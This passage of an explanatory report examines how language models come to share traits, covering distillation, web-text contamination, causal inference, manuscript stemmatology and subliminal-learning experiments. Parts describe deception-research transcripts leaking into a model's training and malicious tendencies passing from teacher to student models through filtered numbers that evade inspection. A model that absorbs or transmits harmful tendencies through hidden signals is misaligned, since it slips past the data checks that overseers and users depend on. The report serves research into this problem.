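# Telling inherited traits from convergent traits in language models

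## How two models come to share a trait

Language models from different developers often share odd habits of wording, preference or error. Such a habit may have passed from one model to the other, or each may have developed it separately. For example, in the online post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, a user typed "Tell me a funny joke" into OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three replied that scientists don't trust atoms because atoms make up everything.

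When the user asked each of the three models for five more jokes, only one joke, about skeletons having no guts, appeared twice. But all three gave the same "#1 fact about the ocean", that it produces at least half of the world's oxygen, and Claude and Gemini each chose it after listing other candidates. For Axios' *AI asks* (2025), reporters asked five chatbots for the funniest joke they knew. Claude and Meta AI told the same one, about a library visitor looking for books on Pavlov's dogs and Schrödinger's cat, while the other three each told a different joke. Parikh's *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that newer models still agree on choices as arbitrary as which tree to name (oak).

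Emily Wenger, a Duke University professor who studies similarities between models, told Kayser-Bril (2025), in *Are all LLMs the same?*, that people expect models to agree in grammar and in facts. The similarities that need explaining are in traits that correctness does not require. A trait here means a measurable regularity in a model's behaviour, such as a habit of wording, a preference, a refusal pattern or a harmful tendency.

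Models could have come to share the atoms joke in several ways. In the discussion of the post, one writer suggested, without testing it, that somebody had published a chatbot's joke on the web and newer models had learned from it which joke a chatbot tells. Such text did exist. *The Last Laugh*, another online post, prints the atoms joke as GPT-4's answer to a similar request in January 2024. Someone replied in the same discussion that human raters with ordinary tastes would push every model towards the same few safe jokes, and also pointed out that developers train on other models' outputs, use models as judges and share public datasets. The joke is also older than chatbots, so each model could have met it many times in human writing. The three identical replies are consistent with all of these explanations.

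### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of adjusting these weights, the network learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, using a huge collection of text called a corpus. Much of this text comes from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) identifies Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that regularly archives billions of web pages, as one of the main suppliers. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

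In symbols, pretraining lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t};\theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the weights. The sum shrinks as the model assigns higher probability to the text in the corpus. Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote that text. A chatbot's answer on a web page pulls on the weights in the same way as the same words from a person.

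Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the two main techniques. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a group of people, another model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result.

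Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, which is usually larger and stronger. It is often ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples the teacher wrote. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

### Routes that carry something between models

Traits transfer most fully when one model starts from another's weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that Cursor continued the pretraining on a code-heavy data mix and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. Composer 2 could have inherited any trait of Kimi K2.5, including traits that nobody at either company had noticed, though the later training may have weakened or overwritten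 some of them.

Developers can also reuse a model's weights without fully retraining it. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes 13 ways in which models and datasets feed into one another. Under weight adaptation, it includes small add-on modules, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) and merging the weights of several models.

A developer can also train a student model on the teacher's text alone. The student then starts from its own weights, and the teacher can influence it only through that text. A single model can inherit traits in both ways. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which combines Meta's Llama 3.1 with reasoning that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled from its much larger model R1. If that small model has a verbal tic,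 it may come from Llama through the weights or from R1 through the text.

Some outputs carry much less information than prose. In the taxonomy of Hong and colleagues, a model may label a dataset, rate a student model's answers during training, or filter a corpus by scoring which documents are good enough to keep. Labels and ratings give the student only the other model's judgements. When a model filters the corpus, the student may never see a word that model wrote, but the model's preferences still affect which human writing the student sees.

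AI-written text can also enter a training corpus unintentionally. DeepSeek has stated that it trained the base model behind R1 on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. In the same statement, reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI models and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. In January 2025, the press had reported that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of using OpenAI outputs to train R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but accepted that the base model had taken in whatever AI text was already online. The denial and the admission can both be true, and either deliberate training on OpenAI outputs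 or incidental exposure through web pages could leave OpenAI's phrasing in a DeepSeek model.

The supply of model-written text is growing. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24 percent of the web pages open to crawlers contained text that a language model had written or edited. Developers filter what they crawl, so the share in any particular training corpus may be quite different.

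Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (the document that accompanies the model's release) describes a trait that passed between models through pretraining data. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional company from Anthropic's published research on AI deception. Its pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from those experiments, without the system prompts, the opening instructions that set up the fiction. The model in the original experiments had been responding to a scenario it was given, while the new model brought up details of the scenario without being given it. A trait can therefore change as it passes from one model to another, and a search for an exact copy in the earlier model would miss it.

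### Routes that carry nothing between the two

Two models can also learn the same thing from a third source. The nonsense term "vegetative electron microscopy" probably began when software scanned two papers from the 1950s and joined words from neighbouring columns. A translation error later put it into some Iranian papers, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot. For *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025), Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and in Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

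Snoswell and colleagues compared what is public about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source of the error. If they are right, Claude could have acquired it without training on an OpenAI model's output. The source is less clear for the later models than for GPT-3, because the phrase had by then spread to more papers, some of which chatbots may have helped to write. Claude 3.5 could therefore have learned it from AI-written text as well as from the old scans.

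A shared dataset has the same effect on a smaller scale. Developers publish example conversations that others download for fine-tuning. Two models trained on the same conversations share a human source if people wrote them, or a common teacher if a model did. In the second case, both models learn from the teacher but not from each other. An observer who compares only these two models may easily mistake one for the other's parent.

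Finally, models with no common source may share a trait because they developed under similar pressures. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists similar network designs, the shared objective of predicting the next token and overlapping post-training methods as reasons why independently trained models may answer alike. If two companies each hire people to choose the better of two jokes, and most people prefer a harmless pun, reinforcement learning will favour harmless puns at both companies. The same can happen if both companies use the same model as a judge and it scores such puns highly, even if it never tells them itself.

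### Inheritance, indirect inheritance and convergence

From here on, inheritance means that a model has a trait because its developer built it from another model's weights or deliberately trained it on that model's outputs. Indirect inheritance means that a model picked up another model's trait from AI-written text that entered its training data unintentionally, for example through a web crawl. This is a middle case because the trait comes from another model, but nobody chose to copy it, and the developer may not know it happened.

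Two models converge on a trait when similar data, objectives or tasks produce it in each of them, without either model passing it to the other. A common source is something else that both models learned from, such as a corpus, a public dataset or a teacher model. Learning from the same human-written corpus therefore leads to convergence. When two students share a teacher model, each inherits the trait from the teacher, and the students resemble each other because they had the same teacher.

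Published work uses some of these words differently. Hong and colleagues describe models as inheriting the properties of anything upstream, including datasets. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) uses "lineage" for a chain of models in which each is trained on the previous one's outputs. In this report, the word also covers chains in which weights are passed from one model to the next.

The distinctions matter most to someone trying to get rid of a flaw, because each origin calls for a different repair.

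| Origin of the shared flaw | Repair that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Inheritance through weights | Start from a different base model |
| Inheritance through outputs | Replace the teacher or drop its outputs |
| Indirect inheritance | Filter the AI-written text out of the crawl |
| Convergence through a common corpus | Correct or filter the corpus |
| Convergence through similar objectives or graders | Change what the training rewards |

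Retraining without the model that passed on an inherited flaw should remove it, but a convergent flaw comes back whichever teacher or base model the developer chooses, because the developer's own data or rewards produce it. Repairs without full retraining can fall short even when the origin is known. For the Jones Foods problem, Anthropic took prompts from the deception research and trained Claude Opus 4 to answer them like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most but not all of the behaviour. The company also began adding machine-readable marker strings to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can exclude them from later training data.

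A flaw may also come from both a reward and training data. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward for that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. The habit then appeared without the Nerdy prompt too. OpenAI also found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which rewarded answers become examples for further training.

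OpenAI filtered those examples out of the data and also removed the reward, which would have kept producing new ones. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and mentions of goblins became more frequent again in that model, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against them to Codex, its coding tool.

How a shared trait arose also affects who is responsible for it. Hong and colleagues note that regulators, auditors and litigants struggle to determine who is accountable for a harm when a model's ancestry is hidden, and that training a competitor on a proprietary model's outputs can bring accusations of theft. To support such an accusation, the accuser must show that the second developer used those outputs deliberately. That developer would not have copied the trait if the two models converged on it,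 and would not have intended to copy it if the second model inherited it indirectly.

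## Why similarity alone does not show where a trait came from

When two models share a trait, the match could have several causes. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, either one causes the other or something earlier causes both (*Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020).

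Two models, A and B, may share a trait for several reasons. B's developer may have used A's weights or outputs (A → B), or A's developer may have used B's (B → A). A corpus, dataset or teacher C may have influenced both (A ← C → B). A training objective or a kind of grader O may also have influenced both (A ← O → B), which has the same shape in a causal diagram as a shared corpus.

### Different causes, the same correlation

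Reichenbach's own example was a theatre troupe whose two leading actors tend to fall ill on the same nights because they sometimes share tainted food. The encyclopedia's numbers for the troupe work just as well for models. Imagine a long list of phrases, a tenth of which are common in a corpus that A and B both learned from. Each model picks up a common phrase with probability 0.8 and any other phrase with probability 0.1, and neither model ever sees the other's text. Each model then uses 17% of the list. If their choices were independent, they would share 0.17², or 2.9%, of the phrases. Instead they share

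$$0.1 \times 0.8^2 + 0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.073$$

or 7.3%, about two and a half times as many.

The same figures can arise without a shared corpus. Suppose B's developer trained it on A's outputs. A uses 17% of the phrases on the list, and B picks up about 43% of those and about 12% of the rest. Both models again use 17% of the list and share 7.3%. The figures are also the same if the two companies have separate corpora but similar graders that happen to reward the same tenth of the phrases. A researcher who had only the two models' lists of phrases could not tell which of these histories produced them.

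An observer who knows which phrases are common in the corpus can check whether model B copied model A. Suppose each model uses 80% of those phrases. If the corpus is the only connection, knowing which ones A uses doesn't help predict which ones B uses, and the models share 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of them. In Reichenbach's terms, the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. If B also copied A, they would share more than 64%. But this check works only if the observer has measured every common cause. Agreement that remains after correcting for web text could come from copying or from a fine-tuning dataset that nobody examined.

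Screening off also cannot distinguish a common source from indirect inheritance. Web text W may have influenced both models (A ← W → B), or A's outputs may have become web text from which B learned (A → W → B). The encyclopedia shows that in both cases A and B correlate, and the correlation disappears when W is held fixed. Dates can sometimes help, as with the atoms joke, which is older than chatbots.

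*Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (Sober, 2001) argues that two steadily rising quantities will correlate even if they are unrelated. If two developers' models give longer answers with every release, their answer lengths will correlate across releases, whatever the reason for each trend. Defenders of Reichenbach's common cause principle reply that successive years (or releases) are not independent samples, so this kind of correlation does not need a common cause. Sober thinks such defences fail. On either view, the two upward trends are not evidence of copying.

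### Inheritance as a difference between two training runs

If B inherited a trait from a teacher T, then B should have less of that trait in a world where its developer used some other source. This gives a way to define the size of the effect. Take one student model and one set of prompts, and let

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[Y(T)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(S)]$$

where $Y(T)$ is the level of the trait after the student trains on T's answers, and $Y(S)$ is its level after the same student trains on another source's answers to the same prompts. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over repeated training runs, since chance differences between runs can move a trait up or down. $\Delta$ is the inheritance effect.

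The comparison is with a student trained on another source's answers, rather than with the student before training, because training on anyone's answers changes a model. A student trained on a thousand replies to requests for jokes may tell more jokes afterward, no matter who wrote the replies.

The size of the inheritance effect also depends on the choice of S. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a student answers 40% of joke requests with the atoms joke after training on T, 35% after training on a different chatbot and 10% after training on human answers. The inheritance effect is 5 points against the other chatbot and 30 points against the humans. Both figures are correct, but 25 of the 30 points come from a habit that the two chatbots share, and only the other 5 are particular to T.

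Only one of the two quantities exists for a released model, because the developer trained it once. Teacher-swapping experiments provide the other by training a second student with a different teacher.

Even a perfect experiment can show no effect from removing a source that is enough to produce a trait. Suppose a student will tell the atoms joke if the joke appears in either its pretraining corpus or its teacher's answers, and it appears in both. Replacing only the teacher or filtering only the corpus changes nothing, because the other source is enough. The joke disappears only when the developer does both. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which means that an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

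A zero therefore means that the student did not need T to have the trait, which is what a developer wants to know when deciding whether to replace T. T's answers might still have been able to produce the trait. Testing this would require training students with each source alone, with both and with neither.

### How much one shared trait counts

Often two models share only one odd behavior, so there is no long list of phrases to correlate. The encyclopedia's example is battered fried seafood, which the British eat as fish and chips and the Japanese as tempura. The technique seems to have come from Moorish Spain, reaching Britain with Sephardic Jews and Japan with Portuguese traders. Historians base this on records of who carried the recipe where, not on a correlation. Without such records, an investigator has to estimate how probable the match would be under inheritance and under convergence.

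Bayes' rule, in the form that uses odds, shows how to combine that estimate with what the investigator believed beforehand:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_0 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_0)}$$

Here $E$ is the observation that both models have the trait, $H_1$ is the hypothesis that B learned from A, and $H_0$ is the hypothesis that the models are unconnected. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the shared trait favours $H_1$ over $H_0$.

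Sober and Steel (2015), in *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, derive an approximation for this ratio in biology. Let $p$ be the probability that a species has the trait. If two species are unrelated, the probability that both have it is $p \times p$. If they split from a common ancestor very recently, one almost certainly has it whenever the other does, so the probability that both have it is about $p$. The ratio is therefore about $p/p^2$, or $1/p$. It is about 2 for a trait that half of all species have, and about 300 for a trait found in one species in 300.

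The same arithmetic applies to a student that faithfully copies its teacher. A common quirk might be naming the oak when asked for a tree, if web text leads about half of all models to do so. A rare, arbitrary and useless marker might be a nonsense word that one model in 300 inserts in a particular context. The table shows the resulting probability that B learned from A for two illustrative priors. A prior of one in ten might suit a pair of models already under suspicion, and one in a thousand might suit a pair picked at random.

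| Prior probability that B learned from A | After finding the common quirk in both (ratio 2) | After finding the rare marker in both (ratio 300) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 23% |

Even the rare marker leaves a randomly chosen pair more likely unconnected than not.

Real copying is also imperfect, and later training can erase what a model once picked up. Sober and Steel allow for change since the common ancestor with the formula

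$$1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-2rt}$$

where $t$ is the time since the two lines split and $r$ is the rate at which the trait changes. When the exponential term has fallen to 0.1, the ratio for the rare trait drops from 300 to about 31, and the ratio for the common one from 2 to 1.1.

Shared quirks that are each weak evidence can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Eight independent quirks with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would give a combined ratio of 256. But if all eight come from the same stretch of web text, they are close to a single piece of evidence. Searching for matches can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If model A has 3,000 rare habits, and an unconnected model has each of them with probability 1 in 300, an investigator who checks them all should expect to find about ten in common.

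### Useful similarities and shared mistakes

Biologists call a similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor a homology, and one that arose separately a homoplasy. A homoplasy can make distant species look like close relatives, so biologists need to tell the two apart. Darwin wrote that adaptive characters are "almost valueless" for working out descent, since unrelated animals come to resemble each other when they adapt to similar conditions. His example was the body shape and fin-like limbs of whales and fishes, which suit both for swimming. The National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin’s Origin* (2010) contrasts this kind of similarity with the tailbones of humans and monkeys, which are good evidence of common ancestry because humans have no use for them.

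Traits that training rewards are the closest equivalent in language models to adaptive traits in biology. If graders at every company prefer polite answers, models are likely to become polite independently, so politeness in two models is almost no evidence about whether one learned from the other. A shared trait that no grader would reward is better evidence. Sober (2024), in *Common Ancestry*, attributes to Darwin the corresponding view in biology that neutral or harmful similarities are stronger evidence of common ancestry than useful ones.

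A useful trait can still be strong evidence of common ancestry. The genetic code does the same essential job in every organism, yet biologists regard its near-universality as strong evidence that organisms share an ancestor. Sober and Steel explain that selection can also preserve a trait once a lineage has it, so descendants keep what their ancestor had. The similarity can then be stronger evidence than similarity in a neutral trait. A formatting style might persist this way in language models if graders would accept any of a dozen styles but nothing in later training favors changing the one a model already has. The investigator still has to ask how often models would arrive at that particular version of the trait independently.

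Textual critics, who reconstruct lost works from surviving copies, use a similar rule, which Paolo Chiesa explains in Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). When several manuscripts share a correct reading, each scribe may simply have copied accurately, so the agreement doesn't show any special connection between them. But if they share a mistake, one scribe probably made it and later scribes copied it.

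Chiesa's example is Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them, now in Valenciennes and London, have the senseless word "actibus" where Seneca wrote "ac talibus". Chiesa takes this as proof that both descend from a lost copy containing the error. The same two manuscripts also have the ordinary word "nimium" in place of the rare "mimum". Chiesa does not treat that match alone as evidence of shared descent, because two scribes could easily have made the same slip.

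A mistake is useful for tracing descent only if scribes are unlikely to make it independently and unlikely to correct it. The University of Helsinki's *Error, indicative or significant*, an entry in a lexicon of manuscript studies, says that some scholars treat this as a matter of degree and weight errors differently, which brings the method close to the likelihood ratio.

A trait shared by two models is better evidence of a common origin when they are unlikely to have acquired it independently. Two models can both name the capital of France correctly without any common history, but if both invent the same nonexistent book, they may well have one. The absence of a shared error is weak evidence against copying, because developers can correct conspicuous errors, such as a model naming a rival company as its maker.

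The manuscript method is harder to apply when a scribe works from more than one copy, which textual critics call contamination. A careful scribe with two copies can use each to correct the other, and the result may have so few visible errors that it looks like the most faithful copy of the original. Chiesa quotes the German critic Paul Maas: "No specific has yet been discovered against contamination" (a "specific" is a remedy). Later critics are less pessimistic and draw diagrams in which lines of descent merge as well as split.

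Contamination is normal in language models, because a model's weights, fine-tuning examples and pretraining text can all come from different places. A family tree with one parent per model leaves out most of these sources.

Editors can also rule out one manuscript as the source of another by finding an error in it that the other lacks. The oldest of the three Seneca manuscripts, in St. Gallen, garbles a phrase that the other two have right, so their scribes are very unlikely to have copied the phrase from it. This method does not work for models, because a student model never reproduces everything its teacher does and may have learned the correct answer elsewhere. Model B may therefore have learned from model A even if it lacks some of A's errors.

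### Counting models that are not independent

People often count similar models as evidence of convergence. If ten models from different companies share a flaw, they argue, training must naturally produce it. Francis Galton objected to the same kind of argument in the 1880s. The anthropologist Edward Tylor had compared marriage and descent customs in 350 cultures and inferred that societies pass through the same stages of development. Galton replied that cultures also borrow customs from one another and inherit them from common ancestors. *Parasites and politics* relays his point that customs with a common source are duplicate copies of one original, so researchers should not count them as separate outcomes.

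Researchers still make this error, now known as Galton's problem. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated nations whose traits depended strongly on shared cultural ancestry but had no causal effect on each other. Ordinary regressions found a relationship in as many as 36% of the simulations, when chance alone should give 5%. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations between nations, controlling for geography and ancestry, and half were compatible with no association.

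A standard formula puts a number on the problem. If $n$ measurements each have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$, then their average has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+(n-1)\rho)$. They are as informative as a smaller number of independent measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten models at $\rho = 0.5$ count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent cases. A hundred count as just under 2, and adding more models cannot raise the count above $1/\rho$, which is 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of upper limit for panels of language models that judge other models' answers.

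Repeated ratings from one model stop adding much information sooner than ratings from different models do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

Errors by models from different companies are also far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 problems that asked whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models could raise that number to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the problems, whereas nine independent models would all have been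 wrong on fewer than one.

These numbers weaken the argument from counting, but they are not evidence of copying. The correlation $\rho$ measures how much the models' errors overlap, whatever the cause. If nine models share a flaw but count as only two independent cases, the overlap could come from distillation, a common corpus or similar graders.

### Unrelated, or trained on the same data

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which describes what the data would look like if nothing of interest were going on. When language models share a trait, researchers can test against two different nulls. The first is that the models have nothing in common that could produce the match. The second is that they learned from overlapping text but neither received anything from the other. Evidence strong enough to reject the first may not count against the second.

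Kohli's study tested whether hard problems alone explained the errors that models shared. Kohli grouped the problems by how much human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within the groups. This preserved each model's error rate and the difficulty of the problems but broke any other link between the models. The shuffled data had an average correlation of only 0.060, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near the real figure of 0.391. Difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement, therefore cannot explain the overlap. Shared training data still could, because the shuffling removed its effect along with every other link between the models.

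The choice of null hypothesis can greatly change a likelihood ratio. Sober and Steel's calculation assumes that separate lineages have independent ancestors, which for models corresponds to "unrelated". Suppose the rare marker appears in one model in 300 overall, but in half the models trained on a certain web crawl. For two models trained on that crawl, $p$ is 1/2 and the ratio is 2. With a prior of one in ten, the probability that B learned from A falls from 97% to 18%.

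The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is probably a real case of this kind. It is arbitrary and useless, so two models are unlikely to have invented it separately, and its appearance in both is excellent evidence that they are related in some way. But if both took it from Common Crawl, as Snoswell and colleagues think likely, it is poor evidence that one model copied the other.

To test whether shared training data alone could explain a trait, researchers need to estimate how often models acquire it from that data without copying. They can do this using comparison models trained separately on the same data. Exact tests of independence instead check for traces of each run's random starting weights or data order, which a shared corpus cannot reproduce.

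### From a model's lineage to one of its traits

Proof that B's developer trained B on A's outputs establishes B's lineage but not the origin of any particular trait, because B also learned from everything else in its training data. For instance, Cursor's Composer 2 undoubtedly descends from Kimi K2.5. If both tell the atoms joke, Composer 2 may have kept it from Kimi's weights, but Cursor's further training could also have taught it the joke, or could have been enough to teach it if Kimi had never told it.

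The inheritance effect can be small even when most students share a trait with their teacher. In a hypothetical case, 60 of 100 students tell the atoms joke after training on a teacher that never tells it, and 66 of 100 do after training on a teacher that tells it. If the second teacher never removes the joke from a student that would otherwise tell it, only 6 of those 66 students would lack the joke had they trained on the first teacher. So even when a joke-telling student is known to have had the second teacher, the chance that it needed that teacher to tell the joke is 6 in 66, or about 9%.

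A nonsense word might appear in 0 of 100 students of the first teacher and 30 of 100 students of the second, in which case all 30 got it from that teacher. If a student both uses the nonsense word and tells the atoms joke, its developer could remove the word by changing teachers, but the model would very likely still tell the joke.

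## Experiments that train one model on another's outputs

Researchers who train the student models themselves can measure inheritance directly. They also control which trait the teacher has and which text the student learns from. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in which the teacher's text had no visible connection to the trait.

### A preference for owls, passed on through numbers

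Cloud's team instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the instruction, and asked it about its favourite animal in many different ways. The copy named owls far more often than it had before training.

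Nature published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Both groups trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone cannot explain the gap of about 50 percentage points.

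Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. Students of a teacher that gave malicious answers became more likely to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the training data. In another version, students trained on a harmful teacher's reasoning about maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that looked harmless and reached the right answer. These students still picked up the harmful behaviour, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

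In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had left some meaningful references to the traits in the data. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that generated the numbers could not identify which numbers were associated with a trait better than chance.

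Changing the student provides better evidence on this point. If the lists contained a hint about owls that any model could use, any model should learn from it. But lists written by GPT-4.1 nano, a small version of GPT-4.1, changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano and not those of Qwen2.5, a model from Alibaba. Different GPT models also mostly failed to influence one another. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues think OpenAI trained from the same earlier checkpoint.

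### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, whatever the prompts were about.

A simplified version shows why. Call the shared starting weights $\theta_0$, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change to them, so that its weights are $\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon u$. Here $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change. If training shifts the student's weights by $\delta$, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

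$$\|\theta_0 + \delta - \theta_T\|^2 - \|\theta_0 - \theta_T\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta \cdot u$$

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the student gets closer to the teacher whenever its step is small and points at least partly in the teacher's direction, meaning that $\delta \cdot u$ is positive.

It remains to show that a step on unrelated prompts does point that way. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some prompt respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J u$. If the student reduces the squared difference by one gradient step of size $\eta$, the step is $\delta = \eta\varepsilon J^{\top} J u$, and therefore

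$$\delta \cdot u = \eta\varepsilon\,\|Ju\|^2$$

Because a square is never negative, the student moves towards the teacher on any prompt where the teacher's change affects its outputs at all, including a request for numbers. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in many other ways, and a step that reduces those differences need not point along $u$.

The theorem covers a single tiny training step and the weights as a whole. Ordinary fine-tuning takes many larger steps, and a student can move closer to its teacher overall without acquiring a particular preference. But the theorem isn't specific to language. The team showed that a small student image classifier could learn to recognise handwritten digits by training on its teacher's other outputs, without seeing a digit or any of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

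In the owl experiment, the teacher got its preference from an instruction, which leaves the weights unchanged, so the theorem does not strictly apply. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that case through the model's activations, the values it computes internally while processing text. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts these activations by roughly the same vector on every prompt. When the researchers added this vector to a model without the instruction, the numbers it wrote passed on the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the numbers passed on almost none of the preference.

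The students learned a similar vector, and resetting their activations along it removed more than half of the acquired preference. The vector also has model-specific side effects. Adding a model's own vector for a trait usually helped it predict number lists it had written when instructed to show that trait. But adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo, an open model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

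A model can therefore inherit a trait from text even when neither a person nor a classifier can find any sign of the trait in it. For example, finding no mention of owls in a student's training data does not rule out that its teacher liked owls. But this kind of transfer works mainly between models with the same starting weights, so it is a poor explanation for a quirk shared by, say, a GPT model and a DeepSeek model.

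### How robust the effect is

Experiments with open models usually train the student by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the result is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can use. Full fine-tuning has no such limit.

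Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists per dataset. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, with weaker transfer at lower and higher ranks. A preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, as Blank and colleagues also found.

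The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of particular training settings.

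Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute part of that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief's team had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every rank. Low ranks need larger steps, so they had hardly learned the preference at that rate. When Feng's team tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on about 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

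More data closed most of that gap. With 500,000 different lists, students at every LoRA rank tested acquired a strong preference for cats, and so did a fully fine-tuned student. Repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not have the same effect. LoRA therefore makes subliminal learning easier but is not necessary for it.

In their reply, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference, which an ordinary developer would have no reason to do. When they chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number lists, owl and dog preferences hardly transferred at any rank. They also tested students with the same default system prompt used in training, so their results do not contradict the sensitivity to prompts that Nief's team found.

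The dispute also shows that a failed transfer proves little. Blank and colleagues had found that preferences for rabbits and frogs did not pass between copies of Qwen2.5, and had a plausible explanation, since the vectors for those animals did not change the model's preferences either. But Feng's team got both preferences to transfer strongly at rank 1 with a tuned learning rate.

### Traits that a student could not have learned elsewhere

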